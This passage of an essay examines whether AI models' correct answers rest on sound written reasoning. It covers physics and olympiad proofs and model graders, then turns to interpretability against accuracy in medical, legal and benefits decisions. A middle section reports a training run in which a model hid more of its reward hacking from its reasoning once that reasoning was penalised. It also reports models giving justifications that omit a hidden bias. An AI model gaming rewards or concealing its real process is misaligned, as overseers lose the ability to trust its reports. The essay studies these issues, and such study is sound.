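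### How the physicists and models labelled the errors

Checking a final answer is fairly easy, but finding the first false step takes knowledge of the subject and a close reading. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels and produced its own, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The lead author combined the physicists' labels with the models' and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

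The two sides agreed on whether the answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions they both covered, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a false step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps picked at random. Human annotators also disagreed with one another. In a pilot where six of them labelled the same 18 solutions, pairs agreed on whether there was an error 86% of the time and on the exact step 43% of the time.

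The figure of 24 is uncertain. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions, and GPT-5.5 took part in the labelling although it had written a third of the solutions. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that access to the correct answers may have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss. Even if every label is right, two cases out of 154 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 5%. Yeadon and colleagues offer the two cases only as illustrations.

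The published answers were not always reliable either. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and judged 16 of the official answers wrong or physically defective. Without their corrections, the grading would have failed a model that reasoned well about one of those 16 questions and passed one that reproduced the official mistake.

### Olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs are a stricter test, because an important omission can make a proof fail even if every statement in it is true. In the largest study of this kind, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, and they used guidelines on which omissions were acceptable.

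Some of the problems came from a benchmark that scores only the final answer. For these, the researchers collected solutions with correct answers and asked the judges whether the proofs were valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores for final answers, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

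Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues use this agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, which makes *p* about 5%. But most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error. Two judges may well miss the same subtle error and agree on the wrong verdict, so the true rate could be higher.

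*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives a worse figure for models of that period. Human checkers found sound reasoning behind 49.6% of 117 correct answers to olympiad problems. In one group of 31 problems, the models got 13 answers right, none with sound reasoning.

Models have since improved a lot. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 97% on two well-known final-answer contests, and the best models now also do well in difficult proof contests. Grading by language models has improved too. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, automated and human graders gave almost all solutions the same score. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a panel of olympiad medallists audited 50 proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol had graded and agreed with its verdict on 48.

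Weaker graders can be very sensitive to their instructions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a worthless solution that a human scored 0 on the usual seven-point olympiad scale. Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave it an average of 0.85 over 16 attempts. When the instructions included a list of items to reward, the average rose to 5.75, and the model awarded points for claims it had called invalid under the shorter instructions.

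Even strong models can be inconsistent when they write and then judge bad reasons for right answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write correct answers with deliberately wrong explanations, then asked each model whether its own explanation fitted that description. The average score was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score may mean the model failed to recognise a bad explanation or failed to write one.

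### Small models and model graders

Advani used language models as graders and reached a much more alarming result than Yeadon and colleagues. Advani tested three small models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on school mathematics, science questions, and questions that require combining facts from several documents. Three other language models scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. Advani called a reasoning trace flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's.

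Advani chose the threshold after trying values from 0.7 to 0.9. Its effect depends heavily on the length of the trace. A four-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.75 and is classed as flawed, while a five-step trace with one wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes. A ten-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.9 and passes even if the error is fatal. Advani acknowledges that an average can miss failures of the argument as a whole. Averaging can also cause a short trace to be classed as flawed for a mistake that the model repaired.

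The graders agreed with one another moderately well on 500 steps, scoring 0.657 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But agreement between three language models does not show that an expert would agree with them, and Advani does not report a comparison with expert marks. The high percentages are a good reason to have experts examine such traces, but the true share of correct answers that lacked a good argument could be much lower.

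The study also tested ways to improve the models' reasoning. Giving them the relevant facts along with the question raised their reasoning scores, most of all on the questions about several documents. Asking them to criticise their own reasoning usually lowered the scores. Advani suggests that models of this size produce text that looks like reflection but adds new errors.

### Steps that the source does not support

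In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied questions that a model can answer from passages supplied with them. They call a step unfaithful if it contradicts the passages or adds a claim that the passages neither state nor imply. For example, if the passages say only that a treaty was signed in Vienna, and the model adds that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the step is true but unfaithful.

Among the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended with the correct answer. People working in pairs labelled the traces, and their agreement on whether a step was faithful was 0.82 on the same kind of scale as Advani's. The 437 traces are not a typical sample, because Pham and colleagues started with 160,000 traces from ten models and chose ones on which three automated judges had disagreed, to make a hard test.

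### Why the percentages are not comparable

A reader could easily take these results for competing estimates of one quantity, but they measure different things:

| Study | Percentage | Share of what | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | 16% had a false step | Correct answers | Physicists, language models and the lead author |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 1% had no valid argument | Correct answers | The same |
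| *Right Is Not Enough* | 50.4% had unsound reasoning | Correct answers | People |
| Advani | 50–69% had an average step score below 0.8 | Correct answers | Three language models |
| Pham and colleagues | 49.5% had a correct answer | Traces with an unfaithful step | People |

The last row gives the share of flawed traces that reached the right answer, while the other rows give the share of right answers whose traces had flaws. In the physics data, the 24 solutions with both a correct answer and an error are 16% of the 154 correct answers and 22% of the 107 solutions that contain an error. The gap can be far wider. Suppose 200 traces have an unfaithful step and 99 of them (49.5%) end correctly. If another 800 traces are faithful and correct, 11% of all correct answers come from traces with an unfaithful step. If instead only 100 others are faithful and correct, the share is about 50%.

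The definition of a flaw matters just as much. The 24 physics solutions with a correct answer and a false step had a median length of ten steps. With one wrong step each, most of them would score about 0.9 by Advani's method and pass. Yeadon and colleagues would have counted each of them as containing an error. A strict mathematical judge might also have rejected some of the 130 clean solutions for leaving out a proof.

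Yeadon and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of 2026 on very hard questions, while Advani tested small models on much easier ones. Stronger models plausibly have good arguments for their correct answers more often, but we can't tell from these studies how much more often. To measure the difference, the same graders would have to mark both kinds of model on the same questions.

### The written argument and the computation behind it

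All these grades apply to the text that a model wrote, which doesn't show whether the model reached its answer that way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote that it had carried the 1, although it had added the numbers by another method. A model could also recall that 15% of 80 is 12, write the step "80 × 0.15 = 12", and get full marks for it even though the step had no influence on its answer.

Pham and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to the source from faithfulness to the model's own process. A step can contradict the source yet accurately report what led the model to its answer, or it can agree with the source without having affected the answer.

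Researchers can test the second kind of faithfulness by adding an influence and looking for it in the trace. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. On MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark that Yeadon and colleagues discuss, hidden influences were harder to detect from a trace when they mainly affected the final answer than when they shaped the steps leading to it.

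Training can make these omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) explaining that this was a small run and not part of any production model.

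During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

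In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though the comparison covers only two runs. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning still had some value as evidence. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

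Yeadon and colleagues asked for physics solutions in numbered steps, so their experts marked arguments that the models had written for a reader. The models could have reached some of their answers in another way, so the finding that 152 of 154 correct answers had a valid argument applies only to the written arguments. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote a third of the solutions, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, though there is no evidence that it disguised anything here.

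This may not matter to someone who wants to know whether one answer is right, because they can check the argument themselves. It matters more to someone who wants to predict the model's next answer, because that answer depends on the process the model actually uses.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can check proofs written in Lean, a language that spells out each step in enough detail for a program to confirm that it follows from the axioms and from results already proved. In 2025, having to write proofs this way still severely limited what models could solve. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a set of problems from a benchmark of university contest problems, while the best model that wrote computer-checkable proofs solved less than 19% of the whole benchmark.

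By November 2026, AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of famous open problems, including the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. The conjecture implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has been certified in Lean and that human experts have read and understood it.

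The certificate shows that the argument is valid. Lean would reject a line such as 80 × 0.2 = 12, so a checked proof cannot contain a false step, even one that another error cancels or that doesn't affect the conclusion. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

The certificate does not show how the model arrived at the argument. The model may have adapted a known technique, tried many dead ends, followed a mistaken idea that happened to lead somewhere useful, or memorised the proof word for word. Lean would accept the proof in any of these cases. Similarly, chemists accept the ring structure of benzene because of the evidence for it, although the chemist August Kekulé said it came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail.

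A valid proof can contain unnecessary steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) removes parts of proofs and asks models to fill the gaps. In one example, the removed part was a redundant step in a proof written by a language model. The benchmark accepts any replacement for that step, as long as the whole proof still reaches its conclusion.

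A benefits office could use the same idea by requiring a checkable derivation from its regulations before making any payment. Such a derivation exists for a claimant with both documents, even if the lax model recommended the payment under the wrong rule. None exists for a claimant with only one document, so the office would catch the model's mistake before paying. The model's rule would still be unsound, and the safeguard would work only because someone had written out the regulations in full.

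## Clinical models and the dispute over whether accuracy is enough

Doctors estimate a pneumonia patient's chance of dying from incomplete medical knowledge and the records of earlier patients, since they have no written regulations from which to derive it. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model on such records so that hospitals could admit the patients most likely to die and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky to try on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

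### Asthma and pneumonia

The researchers compared their models by AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. On one set of records, the networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, scored 0.77. Another program was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One rule, which alarmed the researchers, was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

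The rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than average. Without hospital treatment, their risk of death would have been much higher.

In an invented example, 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they get intensive care. If they were sent home instead, 20% of them would die. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk exactly matches their past death rate. But if a hospital relies on the model to send 100 of them home, it will expect five deaths, and about 20 people will die.

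Asthma's importance was correct for prediction, because asthma is medically relevant to pneumonia and was associated with a lower death rate. A SHAP score that showed asthma lowering the predicted risk would have correctly described both the model and the records. But asthma patients did well because of the care they received, so their low death rate was no reason to withhold that care. The features did not include intensive care, so no model trained on them could learn how dangerous asthma was without that care.

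The asthma rule is harder to catch than the lax benefits rule because a dedicated test set of asthma patients from the same records would have confirmed it.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the rule about asthma because a less accurate program had found it, but nobody showed that they had. The researchers knew several ways to remove the rule, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. They worried, however, that the networks might have learned similar patterns that they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

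Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which records 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained new models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred model has a graph for each feature, showing how many points each value adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk, and ten further terms for pairs of interacting features. One extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which would raise an average patient's risk from 11% to 25%. A doctor can read each graph and redraw it if it looks wrong.

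This model had the highest AUC of the five that Caruana and colleagues compared, about 0.86 against 0.84 for logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowers the risk, and it had learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s networks had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too, but nobody noticed because the rule-based program had produced no rule about it.

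A bar chart of average importance would have given a doctor little warning, since she would expect to see asthma, lung disease and chest pain on it. Signed scores would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which she could have questioned. But she would still have needed to know about the intensive care that asthma patients received to tell whether the model had found something new about asthma or would endanger her patients.

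### Marks on COVID-19 X-rays

Importance scores were more useful for models said to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used such methods in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) to show that the models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how they first built a model typical of dozens of published studies, then varied it slightly to produce hundreds more. The models did worse on X-rays from new sources, so the researchers looked for the shortcuts responsible and suspected that an arrow on the image was one of them.

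An arrow drawn on an X-ray can predict a diagnosis if most X-rays of infected patients come from a hospital that draws arrows and most X-rays of uninfected patients come from hospitals that don't. The arrow is easy to recognise as a bad reason for the diagnosis, like the snow behind the wolves.

New data also exposed this fault, but might not have exposed the one in the pneumonia models. If other hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care, the asthma rule would have been just as accurate on their records.

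It is unclear whether the X-ray models harmed anyone. ITN's *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but they may have used it only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### The case for accuracy

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, discusses an argument he attributes to the philosopher Alex London. A patient has to choose between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that has worked better in tests, though nobody knows why. Most people would choose the second.

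London thinks medicine is full of effective treatments that doctors have used without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still do not know exactly how lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. If tests are a better guide than theories, patients may die when a hospital rejects the more accurate of two models because nobody can explain it.

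This argument supports using a model only for the task it was tested on. A defender can therefore say that the asthma rule was correct about who dies under current care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) also judges the pneumonia model by its use, calling it good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

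The two sides differ over how to discover such a mistake. Caruana and colleagues found it by reading a model. Finding it by testing alone would have required a trial in which the model helped decide who went home, and asthma patients might have died before the trial revealed the problem. Careful thought about what the records measure could also have prevented the mistake, but the researchers had not anticipated the asthma pattern before they saw the rule.

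The argument also assumes that a model people can understand will be less accurate. That was true in the project's first comparison, but in 2015 the readable model was at least as accurate as its rivals. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends such models against the charge that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice".

### Computational reliabilism

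Some philosophers have developed the case for accuracy into a theory called computational reliabilism, which applies the reliabilist account of justification to computers. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek compare a reliable program to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, which is less likely if an unreliable machine made the first one by luck.

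Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to an imaginary program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They think staff can justifiably trust a dose if the program is reliable, and they describe four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results do not depend on quirks of the model. Hospitals can look at the program's past record, and experts can judge its output.

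Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation methods are a better basis for trust, because a heatmap comes from a second program, and a doctor who cannot see how that program works has no more reason to believe it than the first. Researchers can test the second program too, which weakens this objection. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, lists several ways to do this, such as hiding the features that an explanation highlights and checking whether the model's performance drops. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

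Even reliabilists do not think a high score is enough. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people without convictions, and the network achieved an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result did not come from memorising the photographs. Durán still denies that the network can justify believing that someone is a criminal. A developer can raise accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, so Durán also requires scientific standards, professional integrity and expert judgement.

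Durán also defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, if they occur, so a good record alone does not make a model reliable. By this definition, the pneumonia models were unreliable for deciding whom to send home, because the appropriate range includes asthma patients who are sent home.

This brings reliabilists closer to their critics, because someone has to judge what would be a good reason in order to decide which cases are appropriate, or why a face is the wrong kind of evidence for a crime. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone must also find out how the model reaches its answers.

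Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable prediction does not determine what a doctor should do. Suppose a program correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors might both trust the program completely, yet one might give antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial of breast screening is the best test so far of the argument that accuracy is enough. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results.

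In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the other group, software sorted the scans by risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest, with the software's help.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
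| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more cancers being missed at screening and appearing before the next one. The rate of these cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval was below that limit, so AI met the trial's criterion. The apparent decrease could still be due to chance. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

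The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while about 82 and 93 appeared before the next screening. So AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The researchers assigned women at random, so the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Unless chance explains the difference, this suggests that many of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but it may also lead to treatment that some of the women did not need.

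Even so, the trial strongly supports London's argument for this use. Radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and the researchers did not need to know how the software reached its scores. They measured what happened when people used the software, which a test on old records cannot do. A similar trial of the pneumonia networks would have counted the asthma patients who died at home.

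However, people worked alongside the software. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI. It proposes that complementarity, in which a team does better than either the people or the AI alone, is one sign that the team's answers are reliable. The Swedish trial shows that the team did better than two radiologists, but not that the team did better than the software, because no group relied on the software alone.

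### What a trial can miss

A trial's main results are averages, which can hide a fault that affects few people. Gommers and colleagues found that AI consistently increased the share of cancers that screening found across ages and breast densities. In women with extremely dense breasts, for example, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). There was no such improvement for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

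Researchers can make such comparisons only for groups they have thought of. Suppose the software misleads radiologists about a rare kind of tumour that makes up 1% of cancers. The AI group had about 420 cancers, so only about four would be of this kind. If radiologists missed all four, the share of cancers found would fall by at most one percentage point.

Critics also point out that a trial covers only conditions like those it tested. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. A hospital might also buy different scanners, or let its imaging software read scans without a radiologist. If staff knew that the software relied on a tumour's shape and not on the image texture produced by a particular scanner, they could better predict whether it would still work.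 Otherwise, they would have to test it again.

This reply does not undermine the result in Sweden. A screening programme can keep checking its software because many of the cancers the software misses eventually appear. Continued checking is a much weaker safeguard where mistakes are never discovered.

### Decisions that are right by accident

Lazar accepts that doctors may sometimes use methods they cannot explain. Researchers can test these methods in trials, and patients in a good healthcare system have reason to trust their doctors, because the doctors want what is best for them. Lazar is mainly concerned with governments and companies that use models to govern people, where these conditions often don't hold. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a model predicts that he will be arrested again if released, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

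Lazar argues that power over other people threatens their freedom and equality even when those in power use it wisely. A benevolent dictator makes good decisions but still has no right to rule. To be legitimate, people in power must follow public rules, rely on appropriate evidence and treat like cases alike, and the public must be able to check that they do. This should protect people from both unjustified decisions and "accidentally justified" ones. Lazar compares a society that relies on opaque models to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. Such a person has less control over their life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

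Lazar's examples include Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. It averaged their income, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lawfully claimed benefits for the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, her income comes to $1,000 a fortnight all year, so she appears to have claimed benefits while earning. Her income was relevant to what she was owed, but the system was wrong to average it.

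Lazar wants explanations that show which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, and whether a small change would have reversed the decision, but he does not ask for every technical detail of the model. Where possible, he also wants to know how much each feature contributed, both alone and in combination with others, which ordinary importance scores do not show.

If a claimant has both documents and the lax model pays her, she has received what she is entitled to under the regulations, so she may have no complaint. On Lazar's view, other citizens do have one, because the office is spending public money under a rule that nobody authorised.

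One objection is that human decisions are opaque too. Peters makes this point about science, where an expert who reads brain scans cannot be sure of everything that influenced her diagnosis. Besides reliability, Peters still asks for explanations that are plausible and sufficiently accurate. Lazar replies that institutions can explain their decisions by showing the procedure, evidence and rationale they used, without examining anyone's private thoughts. This is a reasonable standard, but a bad reasoner can meet it. The clerk who refuses people because he thinks they are liars would pass if he wrote the correct regulation on each form.

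The choice is harder if the explainable system makes more mistakes, because more claimants would then wrongly lose their benefits for the sake of legitimacy. Lazar accepts that a good enough purpose can sometimes outweigh objections to how someone uses power, but only if less objectionable means could not achieve something comparable. His argument is therefore a strong reason to look for an explainable system, but it does not show that an opaque one is never acceptable.

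### Justifying a legal decision

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Machine learning and legal argument*, make the more specific demand that a justification of a legal decision show how the decision follows from the law. Unlike a tumour, which is there whether or not anyone finds it, the outcome of a court case is a decision that a judge has the authority to make. The time of day may help explain why a judge was lenient, but it cannot justify the judgment.

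Mumford and colleagues discuss an earlier model that predicted violations of the right to a fair trial. Its developers published the twenty words with the greatest weight, which included "court" and "applicant" but also "January", "February" and "September". The months suggest that the model relied on details with no legal significance. Removing them would make the list look better, but a list of important features is still not an argument for the model's prediction.

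Such a list leaves out how the points combine, as American trade secret law illustrates. To win, a company must show that its information was valuable, that it took adequate measures to protect it, and that there was either a breach of confidence or the use of improper means to get the information. If each of these four points is either true or false, there are sixteen possible cases, and the company should win three. A model that required at least one of the first two points and at least one of the last two would let the company win nine, but a list of the points it used would be the same as the law's.

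Below these points, courts weigh facts for and against each side, and how they combine those facts also matters. Suppose a company disclosed its secret during negotiations, but the other side knew it was confidential. A court can cite an earlier case to explain why the second fact outweighs the first. But a fact about bribery cannot cancel a fact about whether the information was available elsewhere, because they concern different legal questions. A program that weighs all the facts together can therefore reach the right verdict by a legally unsound argument.

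Mumford and colleagues say that legal prediction systems were typically less than 80% accurate, so a judge given a prediction without reasons would have little cause to follow it. Better accuracy would not fully answer this objection, because past judgments may contain bias or reflect laws that have since changed, and the welfare benefit experiments showed that a network can miss the correct rule even when its training data contain no errors.

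They suggest using machine learning for the smaller step of recognising legally relevant patterns in the facts of a case. A separate model of the law could then use those patterns to construct an argument. One project took this approach with disputes over internet domain names, where people labelled only 25 of 16,024 available cases by hand. A judge could check the resulting argument, but she would still have to confirm that the program had correctly identified the patterns in the facts.

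### Which uses favour which argument

London's argument is strongest for narrow, frequent tasks in which the correct answer eventually becomes known and people use the model just as they tested it. Breast screening fits well. The argument is much weaker when acting on a prediction changes the outcome, unless a trial has measured the effects of acting on it. Accurate records of asthma patients in intensive care are weak evidence of what would happen to them at home, so anyone who chooses their treatment needs to know why the model predicts that they are at low risk.

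The arguments from legitimacy and law are strongest when an authority applies rules to people, as in benefits claims and court cases. In these cases, whether an answer is correct depends partly on the rules, and the people affected are entitled to see that the authority followed them. Agreement with past decisions is a poor substitute for showing this, because those decisions may have been wrong.

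Some medical uses also give the model's owner power over people with different interests. The pneumonia project aimed to reduce costs by admitting fewer patients, so a patient could reasonably ask for more than an assurance that the model was accurate. An insurer could use the unrepaired model to predict deaths under current care, and the asthma rule would improve those predictions. But if the insurer also used the model to set premiums, its customers could still ask whether the prices were fair.
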